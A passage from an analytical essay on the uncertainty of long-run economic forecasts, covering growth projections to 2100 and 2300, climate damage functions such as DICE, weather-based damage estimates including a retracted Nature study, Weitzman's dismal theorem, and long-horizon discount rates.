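The common factor represents the rich world. Up to 2017 it is tied closely to average income in the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. After 2017 its growth rate can stay above or below a long-run average for decades before drifting back. A country's relative position also drifts, but it tends to return slowly towards an average shared by all countries, estimated at a little over half the OECD level. Groups of countries can rise and fall together, and the groups are estimated from the data. Most of them make historical sense, such as the former Soviet bloc and a set of Asian countries that grew fast between 1960 and 1990.

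The pull towards the shared average is very weak. Müller and colleagues measure it by its half-life, roughly the time in which half of a gap should close. Their 90 percent range for this half-life, across all countries, runs from 78 to 502 years. If a country starts at a quarter of the shared average and the half-life is 200 years, we would expect it to reach only about three-eighths of the average after a century. Some countries could therefore be converging on the rest even though there is no sign of it in a century of data.

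The model has more than 800 parameters, and the data barely pin down some of them. It is therefore estimated with Bayesian methods, which start from a stated judgment about each parameter, called a prior, and revise it as far as the data allow. The revised parameters then give a range of possible paths for all 113 countries together over the next 50 and 100 years.

### How wide the ranges are

In the middle forecast, the common factor grows by 1.9 percent a year for a century, which makes the rich world more than six times as rich. But growth should have a two-in-three chance of falling between 0.9 and 2.7 percent a year. Income would rise to about two and a half times its present level at the low end of that range and about fourteen times at the high end. The same range for the United States is 0.7 to 2.6 percent, which would multiply income by between two and thirteen.

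The typical two-in-three range for average growth narrows from 2.7 percentage points at 50 years to 2.2 points at 100, because good and bad decades have more time to cancel out. But the level of income is more uncertain in 2117 than in 2067, because small differences in growth have twice as long to compound. Income at the top of the range is roughly four times income at the bottom after 50 years and roughly nine times after 100.

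Even these ranges depend on a judgment that can't be checked against the data. The key parameter is how much the rich world's long-run growth rate drifts. The more it drifts, the weaker the evidence that a century of growth near 1.9 percent provides about the next one. Müller and colleagues chose a prior for this parameter, and their data barely changed it. When they halved the prior, the range for the common factor narrowed to between 1.3 and 2.6 percent a year. When they increased it by half, the range widened to between 0.5 and 2.9 percent. The low end of the forecast is therefore nearly four times today's income with the smaller prior and less than twice with the larger one.

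The authors are open about this, writing that their prior "seems reasonable to us, but others might have different priors". They also argue, fairly, that their approach reduces a seemingly overwhelming question about 113 countries to a question about one number. Readers who disagree with the forecast at least know which number to dispute.

### What economists guessed

Another way around the shortage of data is to ask people who study growth. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018), Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus compared a survey of economists with a statistical method from Müller and Watson. Their median estimate of growth in world GDP per person from 2010 to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

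Compounded over 90 years, that spread in growth rates leads to very different incomes. Growth of 1.4 percent a year and growth of 2.9 percent both lie within one standard deviation of the median, but the first makes people 3.5 times as rich and the second 13 times.

Slides from an early stage of the survey, the Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015), show how far apart the economists were. The survey asked each of them for five points on a probability distribution for growth, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Curves fitted to the first 11 replies had averages from 0.6 to 4.3 percent a year, rates that would multiply income by 1.7 and by 44 over 90 years. The experts also differed in confidence, with one distribution having a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points and another 2.16.

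The project used a survey because its organisers thought the process behind growth changes over time, so simulations from past data might not be informative enough. They also cited evidence that combining experts' estimates reduces error in short-run forecasts, but nobody has been able to show the same for 90-year forecasts. The survey wasn't independent of the historical record, because the organisers gave the experts a chart of growth rates from 1900 to 2000. If a survey and a statistical model both start from the twentieth century, agreement between them is weak evidence about the twenty-first.

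The study was still useful. Nordhaus concluded that prospects were good but much more uncertain than people realised. Rennert and colleagues report that the surveyed economists expected a wider range of growth than the shared socioeconomic pathways cover. Climate researchers commonly use these five scenarios, and anyone who treated the highest and lowest as the limits of what was possible was overconfident.

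### Carrying the paths to 2300

In a project run by Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, Rennert and colleagues combined the two approaches and extended them to 2300. They started from 2,000 futures simulated with the Müller, Stock and Watson model. They then interviewed ten economists, including Daron Acemoglu, Robert Gordon and Chad Jones, for about two hours each, and asked for median and extreme estimates of rich-country income in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

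Before forecasting incomes, the economists answered 11 test questions with known answers, such as how fast China grew between 1980 and 2017 and what it cost to start a business in a poor country in 2018. For each question, they gave a middle guess and a range that should contain the truth nine times in ten. Economists whose ranges were too narrow would miss too often and count for less in the final forecast. Rennert and colleagues report that six of the nine economists they scored passed the usual threshold and the other three got no weight in the preferred combined forecast. This was a good result, since about three-quarters of the experts in earlier studies of this kind would have failed.

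The test can show that an economist knows the limits of her knowledge about the recent past. None of its questions covered more than 38 years, and none asked for a forecast. We don't know whether someone who is careful about Chinese growth since 1980 will also be careful about the year 2300, and we won't know for a long time.

The team kept the simulated futures but changed the probability of each one so that together they matched a blend of the model and the experts. The experts' share of the blend rose in a straight line from zero in 2030 to 100 percent in 2200, with about 41 percent in 2100. The further ahead the forecast goes, the less it depends on data, and after 2200 the probabilities come entirely from the experts.

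Most of the economists expected slower growth than in the past hundred years. Their combined forecasts put only a 1 percent chance on long-run growth below −0.6 percent a year and a 1 percent chance on growth above 4.4 percent. They most often named climate change as the main cause of low growth, but the team wanted income projections without further climate damage, so that it could estimate the effect of warming on output separately. Only two of the ten economists gave adjusted figures. Several of the others said they couldn't separate climate change from other risks, so the final projections probably count some of the damage twice.

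The team also capped the most extreme growth paths. Some simulated countries grew by more than 5 percent a year until 2300, which would raise average income to more than $10 billion a person. Others shrank by more than 1 percent a year and lost over 90 percent of their income. The team used the looser of two limits: the fastest and slowest growth any country had recorded over the same number of years, or the extremes of the survey. Over 50 years, for example, the historical limits were Equatorial Guinea's 7 percent a year from 1958 and the Democratic Republic of Congo's −2.4 percent from 1954. The caps changed less than 1 percent of the values at each end.

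One expert's answers allowed for events that would end global civilisation. The team excluded these answers, explaining that such events were outside the survey's scope and did not fit the assumptions of US policy analysis, and that the answers distorted the combined result. That is defensible for a rule on car engines, since a regulator can do little with a forecast of civilisation's end. But it makes the forecast conditional. The result gives the probabilities of various incomes if civilisation survives and no country does much better or worse than the historical record and the surveyed economists allow.

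### Starting from people instead

Population seems easier to project than income, because everyone who will be over 75 in 2100 has already been born. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) bases a forecast of the century on population. Its model divides the world into 17 regions whose inhabitants are born, work, save, pay taxes, draw pensions and die by the age of 100. Savings flow to wherever they earn most, and each region decides every year whether to adopt the newest automation. Solving the model means solving more than three million equations at once.

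Unlike the statistical model by Müller and colleagues, this one includes people, savings and taxes, so economists can use it to study questions such as how ageing affects pensions. If pension rules didn't change, the average payroll tax worldwide would rise from 13 percent of covered earnings in 2017 to about 25 percent in 2100.

Benzell and colleagues' model is not an independent check on future incomes, because they set productivity growth in each region so that the region's output in 2100 matches projections by Müller, Stock and Watson. The match assumes an older population forecast and automation continuing at its recent pace. They use the average of two versions of the projections, one that forecasts each country from its own history alone and one that also uses other countries' histories. The model's three million equations describe how people would respond to a growth path taken from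 those projections.

The two versions give very different results. Forecasting each country from its own past makes South Korea more than six times as rich as the United States in a century, because it extends Korea's rapid catch-up indefinitely. The *Limits* team mocked this sort of extrapolation in 1972. Pooling the countries avoids this absurd result, but it also almost stops China and India from catching up. In *The Future of Global Economic Power* (2022), Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues used an earlier model to try both versions and a third, in which each region keeps gaining on the United States, or falling behind it, at its rate from 1997 to 2017.

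| Assumed growth in output per worker | Share of world output in 2100: China and India | Share of world output in 2100: United States |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's own history | 43.2% | 12.3% |
| Countries pooled | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| Rates of 1997–2017 continue | 56.0% | 10.0% |

In 2017 China and India together produced 23.7 percent of the world's output and the United States 16.4 percent, so the Asian share rises under some of the three assumptions and falls under others. Benzell and colleagues found the pooled projections implausible because they departed so sharply from recent experience. But they added that countries have often stopped or started growing without warning, and that what seemed implausible to them "may be exactly on target". They were right to hesitate, because choosing the most plausible of the three means deciding how long fast growth lasts, which is what the forecast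 was supposed to determine.

Population forecasts have also proved less reliable than they look. In 2022 Benzell and colleagues used the United Nations forecasts of 2017 and thought their findings would probably survive the moderate revisions that the UN had since made. The UN's 2024 forecast then cut China's expected population in 2100 from about 1.03 billion to 0.63 billion, reflecting seven years of new data on births, mostly in China. When they switched from the 2017 forecast to the 2024 one, China's share of world output in 2100 fell from 25.6 to 14.9 percent, and the American share rose from 11.2 to 14.4 percent. Growth in output per worker stayed at about 2.1 percent a year.

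Automation can also change the projection. In a scenario where AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital ten times as fast as in recent decades, the American share in 2100 is 25.3 percent. The authors chose the speed of that shift, as they did with productivity.

Nearly everyone who will be alive after 2100 has not been born yet. Rennert and colleagues asked nine demographers to review a population forecast running to 2300, and the demographers objected that its uncertainty ranges were too narrow. The lower end of its 95 percent range for births per woman worldwide was 1.66, and they suggested 1.2. The revised forecast had a middle estimate of 7.5 billion people in 2300, with a 90 percent range from 2.8 to 20.5 billion.

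### Whether the next century will resemble the last

All these projections assume that the way incomes moved over the past century is a useful starting point for the next one, a premise Müller and colleagues state explicitly. The century from 1900 included two world wars, the Depression, the end of the European empires and the rise and fall of Soviet communism, so its trends have persisted through a wide range of conditions. When Müller and colleagues used only the data from 1950 onward, their forecast for the next hundred years barely changed.

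Growth within the century was uneven, though. In the OECD countries, GDP per person grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1901 to 1930, then by 2.0, 2.9 and 1.4 percent in the three periods that followed, the last ending in 2017. A forecaster in 1990 who extended the growth rate of the previous 30 years to 2017 would have overestimated rich-country income by almost 50 percent. Using the average rate since 1901 would have overestimated it by about 18 percent.

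Müller and colleagues ran a more careful version of this test. They estimated their model on data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997, forecast the next 20 to 40 years, and compared the forecasts with the outcomes. From 1977, about half of the countries ended up in the bottom quarter of the positions forecast for them relative to the rich world, when only a quarter should have. The decades after 1977 included debt crises in Latin America and Africa and the Soviet collapse. Countries often do badly at the same time, so these misses are weaker evidence against the model than they seem. Chance alone would produce a mismatch that large about one time in seven over 40 years, but only about one time in a hundred over 20 years. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well.

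The authors saw no sign of trouble in their forecasts of the common factor, but the factor grew more slowly than the middle forecast in all six of their comparisons. The six periods overlap heavily, so the misses may all reflect a single piece of bad luck, the slowdown in rich countries. These comparisons are also the only evidence on the parameter that matters most, and they cover 40 years at most. The authors chose their priors knowing how the whole century had turned out, which a forecaster in 1977 could not have known.

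Official forecasters have a mixed record over much shorter periods. The International Monetary Fund has tended to overestimate countries' growth. From 1992 to 2014, the US Congressional Budget Office's two-year forecasts of American growth missed by an average of 1.08 percentage points a year. Some of these errors cancel out over time, so they don't show that century-long forecasts must be worse.

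Long-range official forecasts are harder to judge because forecasters rarely say how wrong they expect to be. Lunsford and West (2023) observe that the US Social Security Administration's 75-year projections do not come from a formal statistical model and mostly lack uncertainty ranges. Official projections also change. Equitable Growth's *Long-Run Real GDP Forecasts* compares two decades of projections for the American economy with what simple trend lines would have given at each date since the 1890s. The trend lines moved much less, even through the Depression and the Second World War. Forecasters who revise distant figures so sharply are probably giving too much weight to the latest few years.

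Rennert and colleagues write that history may be a reasonable guide to population and economic activity but not to emissions, because future emissions depend on technology and policies outside the range of the record. But incomes depend on technology too, which is a deeper weakness in the premise. The economists who supplied their growth forecasts named rapid technological advance as the main reason growth might be high, and some gave the widest ranges because they allowed for events with no precedent in the data. Growth was much slower before 1900, and data from 1900 onwards, however carefully filtered, cover only the period after it sped up.

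## Estimating climate damage in 2100 from yearly weather

The economists who projected incomes for pricing carbon tried to exclude the effects of further warming, so that they could estimate its cost separately. That cost is the difference between the size of the world economy in 2100 with the warming and without it. No modern economy has existed on a planet 3°C warmer than before industrialisation, so economists have to estimate the difference indirectly. Some combine studies of particular kinds of damage into one formula, while others measure how unusually hot years have affected output.

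### The damage function in DICE

The best-known formula belongs to DICE, the climate model that Nordhaus built in the decades after he attacked *World Dynamics*. DICE is an integrated assessment model, which means it links economic growth and the climate. Production causes emissions, which build up in the air and oceans and warm the planet, and the warming reduces production. The model then calculates the path of saving and emission cuts that leaves people best off over time.

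The link from warming to lost production is the damage function. In the 2016 version of DICE, which Nordhaus presented in *Revisiting the social cost of carbon*, it amounts to

D = αT², with α = 0.00236

where D is the share of world output lost in a year and T is the rise in the world's average temperature since preindustrial times, in degrees Celsius. At 3°C the loss is 0.00236 × 9, or 2.1 percent of output. At 6°C it is 0.00236 × 36, or 8.5 percent. Output per person in this version grows by 1.9 percent a year to 2100, which makes people almost five times as rich as in 2015. Even 6°C of warming by then would leave them about four and a half times as rich.

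Noy and Noy (2022), in *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, call α "mysteriously parameterised", which is a little unfair, because Nordhaus explained where it came from. The 2013 version of DICE relied on a published survey of damage studies that turned out to contain several numerical errors. For the 2016 version, Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat collected the existing studies again and had their figures independently verified. Nordhaus then added 25 percent to the damage the studies had priced, to allow for effects they had not priced, such as the loss of species, political reactions and catastrophes, so about a fifth of the 2.1 percent is his own judgment.

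Judgment accounts for more of the damage estimate in the latest version, DICE-2023. Damage at 3°C of warming is 3.12 percent of output, according to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which uses the model. Published studies supply 1.62 points of that. An adjustment for tipping points (abrupt and possibly irreversible changes in the climate) adds 1 point, and the other 0.5 points cover omitted impacts and remaining uncertainty.

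The studies disagree. The early ones, from the 1990s onwards, combined scientific evidence on physical effects with estimates of what those effects would cost. *The GDP-Temperature relationship* (Newell, Prest and Sexton, 2021) reports that their central estimates ranged from a loss of 11.5 percent of world output to a gain of 0.1 percent, for warming of between 2.5 and 5.4°C. Combining the studies is also difficult, because a survey that includes both an old estimate and a newer paper that reuses it counts the same evidence twice. Howard and Sterner's *Few and not so far between* (2017) found that duplicates and omitted variables had made damage seem to rise too slowly with warming. Using their preferred damage curve in the DICE-2013R model raised the social cost of carbon three- to fourfold. The size of the correction depended greatly on how they treated the speculative estimates for warming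 above 4°C, where the curve matters most and the evidence is weakest.

### Pindyck's objection

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made the best-known attack on these formulas in his 2013 article *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* His answer was "very little". He argued that economic theory gives modellers no basis for choosing the shape of the damage function, and that there are no data on large temperature rises from which to estimate it. Modellers therefore choose a convenient curve and convenient numbers, and the precision of the output makes people think they know more than they do.

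The choice of curve makes a large difference. If we replace T² with T³ and choose a new constant so that damage at 3°C is still 2.1 percent, damage at 6°C rises from 8.5 to 17 percent. No study of the world so far can show which curve is right. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, notes that the modellers built up the coefficients in DICE from estimates for particular industries and regions, not from historical records of temperature and output, as readers used to social science might assume.

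Defenders of the models reply that a government regulating carbon dioxide uses some figure for the harm even if it never writes one down, and that a model at least makes the assumptions visible so that other people can dispute them. They can also cite Newell and colleagues, who point out that sector studies can include harm that never appears in GDP and let a reader trace a loss to a specific cause. Nordhaus himself has called for much more work on damages.

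This is a good reason for having a number, since people easily read a missing number as zero. But it doesn't show that 8.5 percent at 6°C has better support than 17 percent. Pindyck's alternative was to use rough opinion to estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would cost. That requires just as much judgment but makes the judgment easier to see.

### A hot year as an experiment

Comparing hot countries with cold ones, the obvious way to get real data, doesn't isolate the effect of heat. Hot countries are poorer on average, but they also differ in their history of colonisation, their institutions and much else, so the comparison has the same fault as the ice-cream seller's sales records.

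Economists can estimate the effect of temperature on growth by comparing a country in an unusually hot year with the same country in a normal one. This is more reliable than comparing India with Norway, which differ in many ways besides temperature. A weak economy doesn't cause a hot year, so the timing of hot years is roughly random. In practice, economists estimate an equation in which a country's growth in a given year has three main parts: the country's own average growth, whatever affected all countries (or all countries in its region) that year, and an effect of its temperature. The first part accounts for lasting differences between countries, and the second accounts for events such as world recessions.

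Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth* (2012) that a year 1°C hotter than usual lowered growth in poor countries by about 1.4 percentage points, but had no such effect in rich ones. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel used much the same data in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production* (2015), but fitted a curve, so that the effect of an extra degree depends on how warm a country already is. In their results, growth peaks at an average annual temperature of 13°C, so warming helps cold countries and harms hot ones, whether rich or poor. They predicted that unmitigated climate change would make world income 23 percent lower in 2100 than it would otherwise be, about ten times the loss that DICE gives at 3°C.

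Estimates based on yearly weather identify causal effects by the standards of modern economics, and they answer Pindyck's complaint that damage functions have no data behind them. But they measure the effect of a hot year rather than of a lasting change in climate.

### From a hot year to a hot century

People can prepare for lasting warming better than for a single hot year because they can see it coming. A farmer who loses a crop in one bad summer may plant a different crop or dig a well if she expects every summer to be like it. The effect of one hot year would then overstate the effect of lasting warming. It can also understate it, because some responses work only for a while. A region can pump groundwater to get through one dry summer, but not eighty in a row.

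Estimates based on yearly weather also leave out whole kinds of damage, such as damage from a half-metre rise in sea level, which one unusually hot year doesn't cause. Newell and colleagues note that the historical data contain no abrupt, catastrophic climate damage, so no equation fitted to them can estimate its cost. The data do cover a wide range of average temperatures, because some countries are hotter than others, but a curve fitted to them predicts damage in a warmer Germany from data on countries that have always been warm.

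The largest difference between estimates comes from the choice to assume that heat lowers either the level of output or its growth. Suppose that a year 1°C hotter than usual makes a country's income 1 percent lower in that year. The loss may come only from slow workers and a poor harvest, so that income returns to normal the next year. Economists call this a level effect. Or people may have invested less in the hot year and never made up for it, so that income stays 1 percent below its old path permanently, which is called a growth effect.

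A level effect and a growth effect both lower income by 1 percent in the first hot year. If every year for 80 years is 1°C hotter, a level effect leaves income in the last year 1 percent lower than it would have been. A growth effect takes away another 1 percent each year, so income ends up 55 percent lower.

If a year's weather reduces output only temporarily (a level effect), growth has to rebound when the weather returns to normal, whereas a permanent loss (a growth effect) brings no rebound. Newell and colleagues found that last year's temperature affected growth about as much as this year's did, but with the opposite sign, which suggests a level effect. They saw the same reversal in the results of Dell and colleagues, who had interpreted them as evidence of growth effects. When Newell and colleagues added temperatures from earlier years to the equations of Burke and colleagues, the total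 effect on growth was never statistically distinguishable from zero.

Hot years tend to follow one another, which makes it hard in this test to separate the effect of last year's heat from this year's. Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Heat could plausibly slow growth by damaging institutions or by making researchers think less clearly, but Newell and colleagues found little evidence for these ideas.

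Growth effects also produce strange results for cold countries, whose gains from warming would accumulate every year for a century. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), which uses several published damage functions, had to cap the benefit of warming to any country at 500 percent of its baseline GDP. A damage function that needs such a cap is being applied well beyond the range where it should be trusted.

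### Eight hundred equations

Researchers who study weather and output have many choices to make, and most published papers report results for only a few of them. Newell and colleagues tried every combination they thought reasonable. They allowed five forms for the effect of temperature (none, a straight line, two kinds of curve, and a flexible line with several bends), five for rainfall, four versions of the choice between level and growth effects, and eight ways of controlling for other trends, which makes 800 equations. They estimated all of them with the data that Burke and colleagues had used, which cover 166 countries from 1960 to 2010.

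To compare the equations, they estimated each one on part of the data and used it to predict the rest. This test suits a forecasting tool, because an equation with too many terms can closely fit the data used to estimate it and still predict badly. Many equations did about equally well. The best ones that included temperature did no better than equations that ignored it, and some of their typical errors matched to four decimal places. The equation that Burke and colleagues preferred, which gave the 23 percent loss, was not among the best in any version of the test, apparently because its separate trend for each country fitted noise.

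Newell and colleagues then used the best equations to project income in 2100 under a scenario with about 4.3°C of warming. The equations with level effects gave a 95 percent range from a loss of 8.5 percent to a gain of 1.8 percent, centred on a loss of 1 to 2 percent. Those with growth effects gave a range from a loss of 84 percent to a gain of 359 percent.

Heat may be harmful even if temperature hardly improves predictions of growth, because it explains so little of the yearly variation compared with wars, booms and debt crises. Newell and colleagues did find harm to output in poor countries and in farming. But once models allow warming to affect the growth rate, fifty years of data from nearly the whole world can't distinguish a future in which warming destroys most income from one in which it more than quadruples income. They thought this range implausible because farming, one of the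 most exposed industries, makes up only a few percent of world income, while services make up about two-thirds. That is a reasonable argument, but it relies on general knowledge of the economy rather than the regressions, and it assumes that services will keep working in a climate unlike any in which they have operated.

The level estimates are close to the damage in DICE. This is somewhat reassuring to modellers, because the level estimates are statistical while the DICE figure is a sum of sector studies. But neither method has any observations of a world at 4.3°C, and neither would account for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

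### The retraction of a famous estimate

In *The economic commitment of climate change*, published in *Nature* in April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research used historical output data for regions within countries, about 20 per country on average. This gave them roughly ten times as many observations as earlier studies. They included daily swings in temperature and extreme rainfall as well as yearly averages. They also tried to estimate how long the harm from bad weather lasts, instead of assuming that it was either brief or permanent.

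They concluded that average income in the middle of the century would be 19 percent lower than without further climate change, whatever happened to emissions, and that the cost would reach $38 trillion a year by 2049. Under high emissions, they projected a loss of 62 percent in 2100. By December 2025, according to Retraction Watch (2025), which reports on withdrawn research, readers had opened the article more than 300,000 times and other papers had cited it 168 times. A network of central banks and financial supervisors had used it to update its climate scenarios (EDHEC Climate Institute, *Climate economics isn't broken*).

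Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025), in *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, found the first problem. They removed one country at a time from the data and repeated the analysis, the Daily Herald reported. Only removing Uzbekistan, which has less than 0.5 percent of the world's people, made much difference. Without it, the projected loss fell from 62 to 23 percent in 2100 and from 19 to 6 percent in 2050.

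The data showed Uzbekistan's output falling by nearly 90 percent in 2000 and some of its regions growing by more than 90 percent in 2010. World Bank figures never show a fall of more than 0.2 percent or growth of more than 7.7 percent, according to the Uzbek news site Kun.uz (*Nature journal retracts high-profile climate study after major data errors*, 2025). The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traced the apparent collapse in 2000 to the figures for 1995 to 1999, which had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source. Because the apparent collapse was far larger than any effect of weather, the equation attributed part of it to whatever weather those regions had, and the projection then spread the error over the whole world and the rest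 of the century.

Christof Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at the Potsdam Institute itself, described a deeper problem in *Matters Arising* (Schötz 2025), arguing that dividing countries into regions had added far less information than it seemed to. A recession in Germany, for example, hits Bavaria and Saxony together. In the part of growth that the Potsdam equation left unexplained, Schötz found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect one. By the usual formula for the precision of an average, 20 regions with that correlation provide about as much information as one and a half independent ones. The Potsdam team had treated regions as independent when they calculated their uncertainty, so their ranges were much too narrow.

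When Schötz allowed for the correlation, average yearly temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect, and an equation without climate variables did better on some tests. The original study found that damage under high and low emissions would become distinguishable in 2049. The correction moved that date beyond 2100.

The Potsdam team accepted most of this. They corrected the Uzbek figures, dropped growth rates calculated across a change of data source, added a control for trends, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The central estimate for mid-century fell only from 19 to 17 percent, but its likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction. The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) reports that the team withdrew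 the paper in December 2025 and said they would submit a new version for review.

The team maintained that their main conclusions still held. But the revised figure of 17 percent is close to the old one partly because they changed the equation as well as the data. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objection, since regions of one country move together because they share an economy, not because they are near each other. His measurements support this, because regions of the same country were as closely correlated when they were more than 1,000 kilometres apart as when they were closer.

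Critics could find these errors only because the paper's data and code had been published and because the errors concerned the past, such as what happened to Uzbekistan in 2000, which anyone could look up. There is no way to check now whether the harm from a hot year in 2060 will last for one year or ten.

### Twenty percent for each degree

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig 2024, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026) estimates that one permanent degree of warming lowers world output by more than 20 percent. Comparable earlier studies had found at most 3 percent. Most weather studies subtract whatever happens to all countries in the same year, which removes world recessions but also any harm that a warmer planet does everywhere at once. To look for this common harm, Bilal and Känzig related world output to unexpected movements in global average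 temperature, which come from causes such as volcanic eruptions and El Niño, the irregular warming of the Pacific.

"The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change" estimates from data for 1960 to 2019 that a sudden 1°C rise in world temperature lowers world output per person by 14 percent after six years, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 22 percent. A longer series, from 1860, gives 18 percent. These temperature shocks partly fade, so the paper scales up the results to estimate the effect of a permanent 1°C rise, which is a loss of 22 to 34 percent. Using each country's temperature instead of the world's gives a loss of about 3 percent, similar to other studies' estimates. The paper attributes about half of the global effect to heatwaves, droughts, strong winds and heavy rain, which depend more on the state of the oceans than on local temperature.

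In their main projection, the world is 3°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation, or 2°C warmer than in 2024, and output per person is 53 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, with a 95 percent interval of 29 to 77 percent. The projection doesn't include growth effects, so the size of the loss isn't due to the compounding that was a problem for Newell and colleagues. They estimate a social cost of carbon of more than $1,200 a ton, compared with $149 when they use local temperatures.

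Their approach has a smaller sample because it uses one global temperature each year, whereas a study of 173 countries uses 173. El Niño occurs every two to seven years, so sixty years contain roughly nine to thirty cycles. If a few warm years happened to coincide with oil shocks or financial crises, the method could attribute their effects to temperature. Bilal and Känzig controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and found similar results in several separate periods. These checks are reassuring, but the sample is still small. Their estimate has also changed since an earlier version of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, which put the loss at 12 percent per degree.

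They acknowledge that their estimate assumes the relation holds for rises in temperature larger than any in the data, and for lasting changes that people expect as well as for surprises. They think adaptation has been modest so far, because the effect looks much the same in early and late periods. They accept that their figures become an upper bound if people adapt far more than before.

If their estimate is right, world output per person would be more than 20 percent higher today had there been no warming since 1960. They say nobody noticed because the loss built up slowly behind the ordinary ups and downs of the economy. That is possible, but it is a large loss to overlook, and the estimate can't be checked against a world without warming.

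*Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, November 2026) refines the older approach. Projections usually add the same amount of warming to every day of the year, although some seasons will warm more than others. Using daily temperatures in 1,659 regions, the paper finds that correcting this lowers projected yearly growth in the middle of the century by a further 0.052 percentage points, about 16 percent of the damage that the simpler method gives. The correction is useful, but the disagreement over the other steps in the calculation is far larger.

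In their August 2026 briefing *Die Kosten des Klimawandels*, Auffhammer, Schwarze and Seneviratne set out to explain why one recent study puts the loss at 3°C of warming at about 3 percent of world output and another at about half. The open questions include which climate variables to use, over what area to measure them, how to count adaptation, and whether damage affects the level of output or its growth. More years of data will help with some of these. For now, a government can find a respectable estimate to support almost any policy, so the estimates give it little help in choosing one.

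### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the likely loss at issue in this dispute might hardly matter, because unlikely and extreme outcomes could outweigh everything else in the calculation. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Weitzman's argument depends on two ideas. One is that money matters more to people the poorer they are. Economists often assume, for instance, that an extra pound is worth 100 times as much to someone whose income has fallen to a tenth of today's, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. The other is that we have to learn about extreme warming from limited data. Weitzman showed that when we are unsure how variable the future is, as well as what its average will be, probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme, which statisticians call a fat tail.

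Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that warming cuts income to a tenth, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it cuts income to a hundredth, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a thousandth, and so on. To find what a pound saved for the future is worth, we multiply each probability by the value of a pound in that case:

100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1
10,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1
1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10

Each disaster is ten times less likely than the one before but adds ten times as much to the total, so the sum grows without limit. On this reasoning, people today should give up almost everything to secure a little for the future. If the probabilities instead fell a thousandfold at each step, the terms would be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, which add up to about 0.11.

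A standard cost-benefit analysis leaves out this problem when it uses a single damage function with no uncertainty about α, and Noy and Noy criticize DICE for doing so. DICE-2023 adds a percentage point of damage for tipping points, which raises the average damage but does not create a fat tail. Weitzman did not claim to know what to do instead, but he wrote that the questions his theorem raised could not "in good conscience" be brushed aside by setting small, imprecise probabilities to zero.

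Nordhaus replied in two papers, in 2009 and 2011. He agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about how economists choose probabilities, but argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra pound rises without limit as income approaches zero. The second condition implies that society would pay nearly all its income to remove a tiny chance of ruin. People don't behave like that, since they accept small risks of death for modest gains, such as when they drive to the shops. The condition would also justify unlimited spending against asteroids and every other remote catastrophe, and society can't spend everything on each of them.

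Nordhaus also objected that society can learn, and can cut emissions faster if warming or its effects are much worse than expected. He ran DICE with a climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide and a much steeper damage function, and found that economic catastrophe happened only if both were true and society failed to respond. This is his best argument if the warning comes in time. It is weaker for tipping points that nobody can reverse, or for damage that arrives decades after the emissions that caused it.

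He was right that the infinity comes from the mathematics, since no one's income can keep falling tenfold forever. Weitzman knew this too, and considered setting a floor on how bad things could get. But the answer then depends on the floor, and past weather records contain no information about which one to use. In the example above, a floor at a tenth of today's income gives a total of 0.1, a floor at a hundredth gives 1.1, and a floor at a thousandth gives 11.1.

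## Long leases and the value placed on distant benefits

Even a government that knew how much damage warming would do in 2200 would still have to decide how much to pay now to prevent it. The answer depends on the discount rate, and over such long periods a small change in the rate makes a very large difference. A million dollars in 200 years is worth about $137,000 today at a rate of 1 percent a year and about $390 at 4 percent. The usual reason for discounting is that money can earn a return. An investment of $390 at 4 percent, left untouched for 200 years, would grow to about a million dollars.

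Economists would like to infer the right discount rate from market prices, but few investments have a fixed end date more than a few decades away. The US Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, recommended rates from 1 to 7 percent for rules affecting future generations, noting that "for extremely long time periods no comparable private rates exist". In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2014, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2015), Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel estimated such a rate from the housing markets of Britain and Singapore.

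### Leases of 99 and 999 years

In either country, someone who buys a freehold owns the home for ever, while someone who buys a leasehold pays up front for a fixed period, commonly 99, 125 or 999 years when the lease begins. Leaseholders can live in the home, let it or sell the remaining years, but the home goes back to the freeholder when the lease runs out. If two flats are identical except that one is a freehold and the other has 100 years left on its lease, they provide the same home for a century, so the difference in price is what buyers will pay today for ownership after year 100.

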